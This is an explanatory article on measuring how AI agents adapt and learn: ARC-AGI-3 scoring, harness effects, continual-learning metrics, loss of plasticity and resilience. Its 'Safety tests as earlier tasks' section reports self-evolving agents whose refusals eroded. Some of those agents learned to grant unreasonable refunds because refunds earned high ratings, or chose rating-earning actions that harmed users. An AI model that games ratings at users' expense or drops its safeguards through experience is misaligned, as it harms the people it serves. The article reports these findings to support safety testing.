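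The instructions tell a model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and how to submit its moves. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the player can slide tiles sideways and wins by lining up the cells whose colour matches a single cell at the bottom of the screen. The player has to discover both rules by trial and error.

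The designers tried to minimize how much prior knowledge would help players. Players need to know that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals, but the games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were really different, the designers compared the length of one program that solves both with the combined length of two separate solutions. If the shared program was at least 50% shorter, the games were probably too alike. Outside the tutorials, the designers rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

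ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines an action as a turn in which the player submits something that affects the state of the game. Reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the system don't count as actions.

### The human baseline

ARC Prize recruited members of the public for 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140 for attending and $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each candidate game once, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games.

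The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed the level, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle values.

Until April 2026, the baseline was the second-lowest count. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this baseline depended too much on luck. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information to choose well, and a wrong choice made the lowest count impossible however well they played afterwards.

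Suppose six people finish such a level in 10, 12, 20, 21, 22 and 24 actions, and the two fastest guessed right at the start. A system that reasons as well as they do but guesses wrong takes 22 actions. It would score 30% against the second-best player and 91% against the median under the formula explained below.

### From actions to a score

ARC Prize calls its measure Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each completed level,

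level score = (human baseline actions ÷ AI's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, the score is (10/20)², or 25%. With 100 actions it is 1%, and an uncompleted level scores zero.

The current documentation caps a level's score at 115%, so that one shortcut cannot dominate the result. A system reaches the cap by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. (The equation in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text also gives 115%.) The cap used to be 100%, so a player who fell short of the baseline on one level scored below 100% overall, even after easily beating it on all the others.

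A game's score is an average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. The score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a five-level game, a system that completes only the first four levels can get at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 67%. The total score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

Four invented systems show what the formula rewards. They play a five-level game with a baseline of 10 actions on every level:

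| System | Actions on levels 1 to 5 | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| Slow start | 40, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 94% |
| Slow finish | 10, 10, 10, 10, 40 | 69% |
| Stuck after level 3 | 10, 10, 10, none, none | 40% |
| Slow throughout | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 25% |

The slow starter and the slow finisher both used 80 actions. The weighting favours the slow starter, which explored early and then applied what it had learned, and this seems right for a test of learning. The order of the last two is harder to defend, since the system that finished the game scores lower than the one that got stuck.

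To save money, ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the median human number of actions on a level. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the effect negligible because a level completed at that limit would score only 4%. But players must complete the levels in order, so a slow learner stopped on one level also can't attempt the later ones.

### Objections to the squaring and the baseline

Critics complained at launch that squaring makes a low score hard to interpret, because 5% could come from a system that solves a few games efficiently or from one that solves nearly everything slowly. ARC Prize replies that with a plain ratio, a system needing twice as many actions as people would still get 50%, which would make near-human play hard to distinguish from much worse play. It also wants to penalise systems that try moves blindly until something works. These are good reasons to count efficiency,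 but the score is still ambiguous unless the number of completed levels is published next to it.

Other critics argued that people who sign up for puzzle sessions are not typical, and that the second-best of ten is a demanding definition of human performance. Chollet answered that many of the testers were unemployed or underemployed, that other AI benchmarks use people with doctorates, and that even the best first attempts took far more actions than optimal play.

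The move to the median answers part of this criticism, but the median covers only people who finished the level. In the public games, participants completed 145 of 342 attempts (42%), according to ARC Prize's published counts, and two games had only two finishers each. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each one, and a typical person playing all of them would score well below 100%.

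The baseline may be easier to beat because people were paid for finishing games, regardless of how many actions they took. They might have taken fewer actions if they had been paid to do so.

### From below 1% to 100%

In March 2026 all four leading models that ARC Prize tested scored below 1%. Their order means little at that level: Claude Opus 4.6 comes first in the revised paper, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in the launch figures that The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. At the end of June the best verified score was still 1.5%, according to Karten (2026), in *Continual Harness*. Then it rose quickly:

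| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 30 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% |

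The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not state which harness was used. A harness is the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test. The score listed for GPT-6 is the one it got with its provider's harness, so the later models were probably tested with similar harnesses.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, using the provider's harness and maximum reasoning effort, took fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even once they could finish the games, but it found that a leading model either fails to work out the mechanics or works them out and then plays about as efficiently as people. If that pattern holds, the score behaves much like a completion rate.

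ARC-AGI-3 can no longer rank the leading models. The cap gives the same credit for 7% fewer actions as for 50% fewer, and ARC Prize publishes single runs instead of averages. Astra's runs with the provider's harness scored from 96.7% to 99.9%, and the highest score did not come from the highest reasoning effort. A difference of one or two points therefore doesn't show which model is better.

ARC-AGI-3 still separates other models that score about the same on fixed puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles with no interaction, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 84% and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 82%. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scored 72% and Inkling scored 3%, though different harnesses might explain some of that gap.

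### Whose adaptivity the score measures

ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every model. It carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features that the model's developer built. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long histories. These are some of the results:

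| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The model is the same in both cases, but the adapter lets it use more of its earlier work. A player learns hidden rules by gathering evidence over many turns, and under the standard harness Astra loses whatever it did not write down. The 62.7% therefore reflects both how well it infers rules and how well it takes notes. Huang and colleagues found a similar dependence on notes in their simulated workplaces.

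The adapter arguably makes the comparison with people fairer, since the human players kept their memories between turns. The standard harness is useful for comparing models because every model gets the same one. The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test, far behind Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. But The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI got 38.3% from the same model by retaining its reasoning and summarising old context. TNW notes that much of the September coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

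A harness can also supply strategies that people worked out, so the score partly measures the adaptivity of the harness's engineers. On a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes an extreme case, a harness with "maximum human intelligence" built in, which scored 95.3% on the public games. OpenClaw, a general harness that ARC Prize adapted for these games, scored 5.2% on them with memory and code execution.

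Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use and that weren't developed for the benchmark. He rejects harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. By that rule, 99.9% is a legitimate result for Astra combined with OpenAI's memory features. A company choosing an agent should test the agent with the harness the company will use, because a different harness could change how fast the agent learns.

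### What the action count leaves out

The action count includes only what a system does during the game. Unlike Chollet's definition of intelligence, it does not adjust for what a system knew beforehand, so practice on similar games can raise the score. ARC Prize tries to prevent this by keeping most games private and making them unlike the public ones.

The question arose in July with Claude Opus 5, because Anthropic had developed the model after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its ARC-AGI-3 result with its score on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

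Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, though his test doesn't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one weak game may be an isolated regression and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Because Opus 5 improved on Witness overall, practice is unlikely to explain the whole gain, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from practice.

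ARC Prize writes that even Astra's near-perfect result does not show artificial general intelligence. The games have a narrow format, deterministic mechanics and fixed goals, unlike most of the world. ARC Prize had warned at launch that a top score would not prove general intelligence.

### Games that are always new

A fixed collection of games stops testing adaptation once systems are familiar with it, so Ying and colleagues propose continually producing new ones. Designers could change the rules, goals or number of players of existing games, combine several games into one, or have language models generate candidates. People would then play the new games to confirm that humans can learn them and to provide a human baseline for comparison.

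The proposal covers more kinds of learning than ARC-AGI-3 does. Some games would require players to work out what other players believe and want, or to learn from instructions and demonstrations. In others, the rules would change during play. Testers could also group games that share a principle, such as gravity, and measure whether learning one game speeds up learning the next.

Ying and colleagues suggest measuring how well a system performs after a fixed number of attempts, or how many attempts it needs to reach average human performance. They would also look at how it explores. In an earlier study they describe, people went straight to the parts of the screen that were likely to reveal the rules, while a standard learning program wandered almost everywhere. They also want to examine what the system has inferred about the game, for instance by asking it questions, though they acknowledge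 that good measures of this do not exist yet.

A stream of new games would make it much harder for developers to prepare for the test, but scores from different months would come from different games. Testers would need human baselines for each batch, or would need to rerun older systems on it, to tell whether the systems had improved or the games had become easier.

### Rules that change without notice

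AdaExploreBench, the October 2026 test in which Wang and colleagues changed a hidden rule partway through, contains 256 episodes. In each one, the model sees cases described by eight numbers, such as a patient's measurements, and chooses among four actions. The rule behind the best choice belongs to one of four families:

- a weighted sum of the relevant numbers
- a set of conditions that must all hold
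- a set of conditions of which one is enough
- a list of conditions in order of priority

The model knows the rule families but not which one applies, which numbers matter or whether the rule will change. It makes 96 decisions in 12 batches. Before each batch, it can run tests on up to 16 cases it invents and see every action's payoff in each. The rule changes after the fifth, sixth or seventh batch. The model keeps the results of its tests, but the software removes earlier decision cases from its context and leaves only their payoffs. A fall in payoffs can therefore alert the model to the change, but it has to run more tests to learn the new rule.

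To calculate calibrated accuracy, Wang and colleagues rate each choice from 0 for the worst action to 1 for the best. They then compute

(model's average − random average) ÷ (1 − random average)

so a model averaging 0.8 where random choice averages 0.5 would score 60%. In the table, change recognition is the score for the model's account of how the rule changed.

| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Cases tested per episode | Old cases tested again | Change recognition |
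|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67% | 88 | 10.3 | 64% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 62% | 99 | 7.0 | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53% | 113 | 16.0 | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | 42 | 5.5 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35% | 23 | 0.7 | 10% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 21% | 13 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 8 | 1.0 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 5 | 0.2 | 6% |

Six of the models had learned enough before the rule changed for their scores to drop afterward. Their scores fell by an average of 27 points in the next batch and were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level in the last two batches. In 36% of the episodes that Wang and colleagues could compare, the model described the rule in the same way before and after the change. The models were better at noticing when a different number started to matter than when a familiar number's effect reversed.

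More testing did not help by itself. When Wang and colleagues required a minimum number of tests, the models tested an average of 54 cases per episode, up from 34, but calibrated accuracy fell by 2 points. When earlier decision cases were left visible, accuracy rose by 9 points on average. The models apparently learned well enough from good evidence but chose uninformative cases to test, although the researchers did not directly measure the quality of those choices.

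The design cannot measure detection delay. The researchers ask about the rule just before the change and again at the end of the episode, which shows whether a model noticed the change but not when. They already keep these questions out of the model's later context, so they could ask after every batch without revealing the change.

### Actions, tokens, money and time

AdaExploreBench does not penalize testing a case, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 every exploratory move lowers the score. This can change which model looks better. Qwen3.8-27B beat GPT-6 Luna by 3 points of calibrated accuracy but tested almost twice as many cases. If each test required a blood sample or a trial payment, Luna might be the better choice.

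The *ARC-AGI-3* paper combines data, time, computing power and risk into one count of actions, which it calls an "opinionated decision". The count works best where actions are expensive or dangerous and reasoning takes little time or money. Suppose one railway agent learns a new booking system with 10 trial bookings, an hour of reasoning and $20 of computing, and another uses 40 trial bookings, ten minutes and $2. With a baseline of 10 bookings, the first scores 100% and the second 6%. A company that can cancel trial bookings for free would still prefer the second.

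Astra used fewer actions than the median human, but its run with the provider's harness at maximum effort cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game. That is roughly 25 times what ARC Prize paid its human participants, who received about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

Tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, are a common measure of how much computing a task needs. On the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time with the Provider Adapter. More reasoning can also save money. Under the standard harness, Astra's run with maximum effort cost about half as much as its run with none, probably because it needed fewer turns.

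ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores and costs on separate axes. If testers also report actions, tokens and elapsed time, readers can rank the systems by whichever resource is scarce in their setting.

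## Scoring learning across a sequence of tasks

A novelty trial covers one change, and testers then reset the agent. In long-term use, nobody resets an agent between jobs, so what it learns from one job can help with the next or damage its earlier skills. Research on continual learning, also called lifelong learning, measures both effects. Researchers give a system several tasks in sequence and, after each one, test it on all of them.

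### The results matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, set out what has become the usual way to record such a test. R(i, j) is the system's score on task j just after it has finished learning task i. Each row of the resulting matrix is a moment in the system's life, and each column follows one task. With T tasks, and b(j) as the untrained system's score on task j, the main measures are:

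- **Average accuracy:** the mean of the last row, R(T, j).
- **Backward transfer:** the mean of R(T, j) − R(j, j) over all tasks except the last. It is negative if later learning has damaged earlier skills.
- **Forward transfer:** the mean of R(j − 1, j) − b(j) over all tasks except the first. It is positive if earlier learning helps with a task the system has not yet practised.

Suppose two agents, the "crammer" and the "builder", learn to book trains, then flights, then hotels. Before training, each completes 10% of bookings of each type. Scores in bold are for the task the agent has just learned.

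| After learning | Crammer: trains | Flights | Hotels | Builder: trains | Flights | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains | **90%** | 20% | 10% | **60%** | 30% | 20% |
| Flights | 70% | **90%** | 20% | 70% | **60%** | 30% |
| Hotels | 50% | 70% | **90%** | 80% | 70% | **60%** |

| Measure | Crammer | Builder |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | (50 + 70 + 90) / 3 = 70% | (80 + 70 + 60) / 3 = 70% |
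| Backward transfer | ((50 − 90) + (70 − 90)) / 2 = −30 | ((80 − 60) + (70 − 60)) / 2 = +15 |
| Forward transfer | ((20 − 10) + (20 − 10)) / 2 = +10 | ((30 − 10) + (30 − 10)) / 2 = +20 |
| Forgetting | ((90 − 50) + (90 − 70)) / 2 = 30 | ((70 − 80) + (60 − 70)) / 2 = −10 |

Both agents would score 70% on a single test at the end. Near-ties like this occur in practice. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on 20 tasks, each using handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. Separate small networks, one per task, averaged 56% and forgot nothing. A single network with a method for protecting old knowledge averaged 55%, but its backward transfer was −19 points.

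The last row of the second table uses a later measure, called forgetting, from *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018). Forgetting is the system's best score on a task before the latest round of learning, minus its score now. In the paper's example, accuracy on a first task goes from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.5 as the system learns three more. Backward transfer shows a loss of 0.2 because it is measured from the initial 0.7, while forgetting is 0.3 because it is measured from the peak of 0.8.

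Lopez-Paz and Ranzato recommend using transfer scores to choose between systems with similar average accuracy, which favours the builder. But a company that now books only hotels would want the crammer, which completes 90% of hotel bookings, compared with the builder's 60%. The builder's backward transfer is also positive partly because it learned each task poorly at first, which left room to improve.

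Chaudhry and colleagues address this weakness with a score called intransigence. They train a reference model on the data from all tasks so far at once, then subtract the learner's accuracy on the task it has just learned from the reference model's accuracy on that task. If the reference model scored 90% on every task, the crammer's intransigence would be 0 and the builder's would be 30 points.

None of these measures includes how fast the system learns. A tester can add this by running the tests more often, which gives the matrix more rows and turns each column into a learning curve.

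### DARPA's lifelong-learning program

In 2018, a year before SAIL-ON, DARPA started a program called Lifelong Learning Machines. Five teams built systems for different simulated settings, and the evaluators needed scores that worked in all of them. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting scores, several of which compare the system with a "single-task expert" that learns only one task.

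| Score | What it compares | Score for no change, or for matching the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | Later scores on a task minus the score when the system first learned it | 0 |
| Forward transfer | Score on a task not yet learned, after learning another ÷ before | 1 |
| Backward transfer | Score on a known task, after learning another ÷ before | 1 |
| Relative performance | The system's performance ÷ the expert's, after similar amounts of practice | 1 |
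| Sample efficiency | The level reached and the practice needed to reach it, relative to the expert | 1 |

The transfer scores here are ratios, whereas Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use differences. Ratios become huge when the first score is close to zero, which probably explains some forward-transfer values above 10. Baker and colleagues suggest an alternative, (after − before) ÷ (after + before), which gives 0.33 for a doubling and 0.85 for a twelvefold gain.

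The program also tried to score performance recovery, the measure closest to adaptivity. The evaluators measured how much practice a system needed to regain its earlier level after each drop in performance, then fitted a line to those amounts over the system's lifetime. A falling line would have meant the system was getting better at adapting. Baker and colleagues judged the attempt unsuccessful and left the measure out of the final set, because some systems never regained their earlier level and noise made it hard to tell when the others had. Baker and colleagues advise testers to set a simple performance threshold for each environment to establish whether a system has learned a task at all.

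Each case study used the scores to compare versions of a system:

- **Household robots (University of Pennsylvania).** For recognising objects, a version designed to learn quickly had a sample efficiency of 3.4, compared with 1.6 for a more stable version. Its performance maintenance was −20.8, compared with −0.4. The team continued with the stable version.
- **Drones (Teledyne).** A component that consolidates memories raised forward transfer from 10.5 to 11.7 but lowered performance maintenance from 1.7 to 0.6.
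- **Driving (HRL Laboratories).** The team cut the strength of a mechanism that protects old knowledge to a tenth. Relative performance rose from 1.6 to 2.1, but sample efficiency fell from 7.1 to 3.2.
- **Open-world exploration (Argonne National Laboratory).** The same learning algorithm averaged −4 for performance maintenance in one environment and 15 in a simpler one, with large variation between runs in both.
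- **StarCraft II (SRI International).** The system consolidated what it had learned in a "sleep" phase. Starting this phase when the system detected a change, instead of on a fixed schedule, raised performance maintenance from −5.7 to −0.5, though the margins of error were wide.

Baker and colleagues see two trade-offs in these results. The first is the long-known one between stability (keeping old knowledge) and plasticity (taking in new knowledge). Of the 18 configurations they tested, 13 met the threshold for forward transfer, but only 3 met the threshold for performance maintenance. The second trade-off is between learning from little practice and learning robustly, as in the household-robot study.

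The driving study fits the first trade-off poorly. Performance maintenance rose from −2.7 to 0.3 when the team weakened the protection of old knowledge, whereas the trade-off implies that forgetting should have increased. The change was just short of statistical significance, and the team had predicted an improvement. Tasks in that test came in short, interleaved blocks, so strong protection preserved half-learned skills, which interfered with further learning when the task returned.

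The scores also overlapped less than expected. Performance maintenance and backward transfer both concern old skills, but their correlation was only 0.33, so a tester cannot infer one score from the other.

### Losing the ability to learn

A system can remember everything it has learned and still become worse at learning. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, call this loss of plasticity. They trained image-recognition networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring them to tell apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. The networks got up to 88% right on the early tasks. By the 2,000th, they did about as well as a much simpler linear network, or worse, although the tasks had not become harder.

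In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to relearn how to walk each time the friction of the floor changed. With a standard learning algorithm, it walked well until the first change and then did worse after each one. Its performance also collapsed after about 3 million steps of training when the researchers kept the friction constant, so prolonged training alone was enough to cause the decline. Most of the network's units had stopped responding.

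Forgetting scores don't capture this because they compare a system only with its own earlier performance on each task. A third travel agent might reach 90% on trains, 60% on flights and 30% on hotels, and stay at those levels. Its backward transfer and forgetting would both be zero. Its average accuracy of 60% would be low, but that could be because hotels are hard to book.

To separate the two explanations, testers need tasks of equal difficulty or a fresh system for comparison. Dohare and colleagues trained a network on 100 kinds of image, adding five at a time, and compared it with networks trained from scratch on the same images. At first it did better than them, so its earlier learning was helping. Its relative accuracy began to fall after 40 kinds, and by the end it was 5% less accurate than they were. A novelty trial would not reveal such a decline either, because of its resets.

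Loss of plasticity and forgetting also need different remedies. Dohare and colleagues prevented loss of plasticity by continually resetting a tiny share of little-used units to random values. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) showed that changing how units respond to their inputs reduced the loss in game-playing agents, but new learning still interfered with old skills.

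These experiments used fairly small networks. Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive. Pretraining may also reduce forgetting, since *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that robot-control models pretrained on large datasets forget little.

### Agents that learn on the job

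Most agents built on language models learn during use by carrying text forward, while the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. The text is kept either in the context, which is everything the model reads while working on a task, or in a stored memory from which the software retrieves relevant parts. Such an agent cannot lose plasticity in the way Dohare and colleagues describe, but old and new experience must share the limited room in the context.

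*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in six fields, including programming, disease forecasting and sales forecasting. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure names and inconsistent formats. It scores higher if it needs fewer exploratory queries, so it benefits from learning how the database works. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer correct.

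The researchers run each system with and without its accumulated experience, as Huang and colleagues did in their simulated workplaces, and compute

normalized gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

An agent that rises from 40 to 70 out of 100 achieves half of its possible improvement, and so does one that rises from 80 to 90. The share of possible improvement achieved separates learning from prior competence better than a raw score does, but it does not show which agent is more useful.

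The simplest method, giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 its full history, did best, with a normalized gain of 25.4%. The same model with a notepad that it had to maintain itself achieved 18.2%. ACE, a dedicated memory system that keeps a "playbook" of lessons, achieved 8.6% and was the most expensive at $62.80 per run. Systems commonly kept relying on early, wrong conclusions despite feedback that their answers were incorrect. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this test, so the ranking of methods may have changed.

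The gain measures whether experience helps with the next problem but not whether the agent can still do the earlier ones. *PATH-Bench* (2026) examines both by putting eight agents through controlled sequences of coding and tool-use tasks. Agents did not always keep the immediate benefit they got from experience, and later experience could alter earlier gains. *LifeMem* (2026) applies backward transfer to several memory methods for agents, so the measures from 2017 can be used even when the weights stay fixed.

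### Adapting in context or in weights

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, November 2026) compared the two routes directly. The researchers gave one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four environments: a code repository, a set of file-management apps, a simulated science laboratory and a financial database. The agent attempted each task 16 times, and the researchers scored these attempts before letting it learn from them. They ran each sequence in five different orders.

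The agent adapted in context by rereading its earlier attempts. It adapted in weights through either reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behaviour in higher-scoring attempts, or self-distillation. In self-distillation, the agent learns to imitate the predictions of a copy of the model that sees a successful attempt or feedback. The context rows below use the best policy, which kept only successful attempts and stopped adding new ones once the allotted space was full.

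| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 28.8% |
| Self-distillation | 27.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Context | 49.4% |
| Context and self-distillation | 48.2% |
| Context and reinforcement learning | 51.6% |

Most of the improvement came from context. Adding reinforcement learning raised the average under all four context policies, but in this case by only about two points, and both results had standard errors above one point.

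Agents with past attempts in context also less often searched the code, consulted the apps' documentation or surveyed the laboratory. This was mostly efficient, since they already knew the environments. But they skipped checks that the current task required. In the database environment, they increasingly submitted an answer without running a query to test it.

Reinforcement learning restored many of these checks and kept the other savings. In one task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people. In one attempt, the agent that relied on context alone requested $31.25 from each roommate and finished without checking the requests. In another, the agent with both kinds of adaptation requested the correct $29.75 and read the requests back before finishing. Over 16 attempts, the first agent succeeded 10 times and the second succeeded every time.

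Checking did not always lead to success. In one database task, the agent with both context and reinforcement learning ran queries in every attempt but passed only 2 of 16. The agent with context and self-distillation ran none and passed 6, so Mirtaheri and colleagues do not claim that the restored checks caused the higher scores. The change in behaviour is still a reason for testers to record checks as well as successes, because an agent that has stopped checking will be slow to notice the next change.

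The main experiment did not measure retention, but a smaller one tested how agents performed when they carried memories from one environment into another. Memories from any of the other three environments improved performance on the code repository and reduced it on the file-management apps. The researchers tested only one trained agent per environment for each of two context policies, so the pattern may not hold generally.

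### Safety tests as earlier tasks

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it. A tester can treat refusal as the first task in the sequence and test it again after each later task. If learning the later tasks weakens the model's safe behaviour, the loss appears as negative backward transfer.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied such losses in "self-evolving" agents, which improve themselves through experience. In the clearest case, an agent built on the large coding model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of software problems three times and summarised the strategies it had used. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this process. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, a backward transfer of −45 points, although nobody had attacked it or trained it on harmful material.

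The share of requests for which the agent produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, less than the refusal rate fell. In about a quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor produced the harmful code requested. A tester who recorded only refusals would therefore overstate the increase in actual harm.

Other forms of self-improvement had similar effects. When software reorganised the steps of a coding agent to improve its results, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new procedure generated three solutions and combined them, which looked harmless, but the combining step tended to choose the most detailed solution, and for a harmful request that could be the most dangerous one. Models that trained themselves on problems they had invented also became less safe in every case tested.

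The timing of the decline varied. Shao and colleagues tested two self-training models every 10 steps for 200 steps and found that the models' safety eroded gradually. A simulated customer-service agent stayed stable for about 50 rounds, then deteriorated suddenly by round 60. Between those rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Testing only at the start and end could not distinguish these patterns. Frequent testing would help most with the sudden decline.

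Some of the study's most striking numbers come from tests with no "before" score, so they show that the agents were unsafe but not that learning made them so. When agents built a tool for one task and reused it in a similar, security-sensitive one, 65.5% of cases ended unsafely. No agent rejected more than about 7% of outside software containing hidden malicious code. In another test, leading models with memory often chose actions that had earned good ratings but harmed users, and none did so without memory. The researchers wrote those memories, so the result shows that such experience can mislead an agent but not how often an agent would acquire it.

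Simple countermeasures helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

Later studies support the general finding with other systems. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) tested Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with two self-improvement algorithms. Refusal rates fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% within 500 steps, with most of the drop in the first 200. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examined cases where stored experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Even harmless experience could do this, because it consisted of instructions for completing tasks, and the agent followed them in situations that called for caution. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) found that an agent can also complete a task by unsafe means and save the method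 as a reusable skill.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) used the strongest comparison, pairing each self-improving personal assistant with a baseline agent that could not change itself and giving both the same ordinary tasks. The self-improving agents completed 47.2% of the final tasks, compared with 35.7% for the baseline agents. They also behaved unsafely in 43.9%, while the baseline agents never did. One agent, for example, wrote itself a tool that hid sensitive details only if asked to.

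The contrast between 43.9% and zero exaggerates the effect, because the researchers searched for tasks on which the self-improving agent failed and the baseline agent stayed safe. Across all the tasks tried in the search, the self-improving agents failed 1,105 times in 3,435 attempts (32%) and the baseline agents 833 times (24%). A backward transfer of about −8 points is therefore a better estimate than −44. Even that may overstate the harm in ordinary use, because the search generated tasks meant to expose failures.

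Testers who add safety to the matrix should report it in its own column. If an agent gains 5 points on each of nine earlier tasks but loses 45 points on refusing harmful requests, its average backward transfer is zero. A column for harmless requests is also useful, because an agent that learned to refuse everything would otherwise appear to have become safer.

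## Scoring degradation and recovery with ideas from resilience engineering

Resilience engineering, a field of safety research that took shape in the mid-2000s, studies how organisations cope with disturbance. It draws on case studies of hospitals, space missions and internet services, which have to keep working when events depart from the plan. Earthquake engineers separately developed a way to express a disturbance and the recovery from it as a single number. People who test AI agents can borrow from both fields, although resilience engineers doubt that a planned test can measure what they mean by resilience.

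### Four meanings of resilience

Resilience, broadly, is the ability to absorb a disturbance, recover from it and cope with surprises. *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future* (Woods, 2015) sorts the technical uses of the word into rebound, robustness, graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability.

Rebound and robustness are easy to see on a success curve. The fast-learning railway agent rebounds most of the way to its earlier level, while the steady agent is more robust.

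Graceful extensibility is a system's ability to stretch when a surprise pushes it past its normal limits. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) describes the opposite, brittleness, as a rapid collapse of performance at those limits. Emergency departments stretch after a mass-casualty event by drawing on new resources and changing their priorities. A railway agent locked out of the new booking system might do something similar by arranging the most urgent trips through a clerk. The success curve would look the same if the agent had instead worked out the new system, so a tester would have to read the record of its actions to tell which had happened.

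Sustained adaptability means keeping the ability to adapt through many changes. A single trial that ends with a reset cannot show it, so a tester would have to put one agent through a long series of changes and check whether it recovers faster or slower over time. Baker and colleagues tried this in DARPA's lifelong-learning program but dropped the measure.

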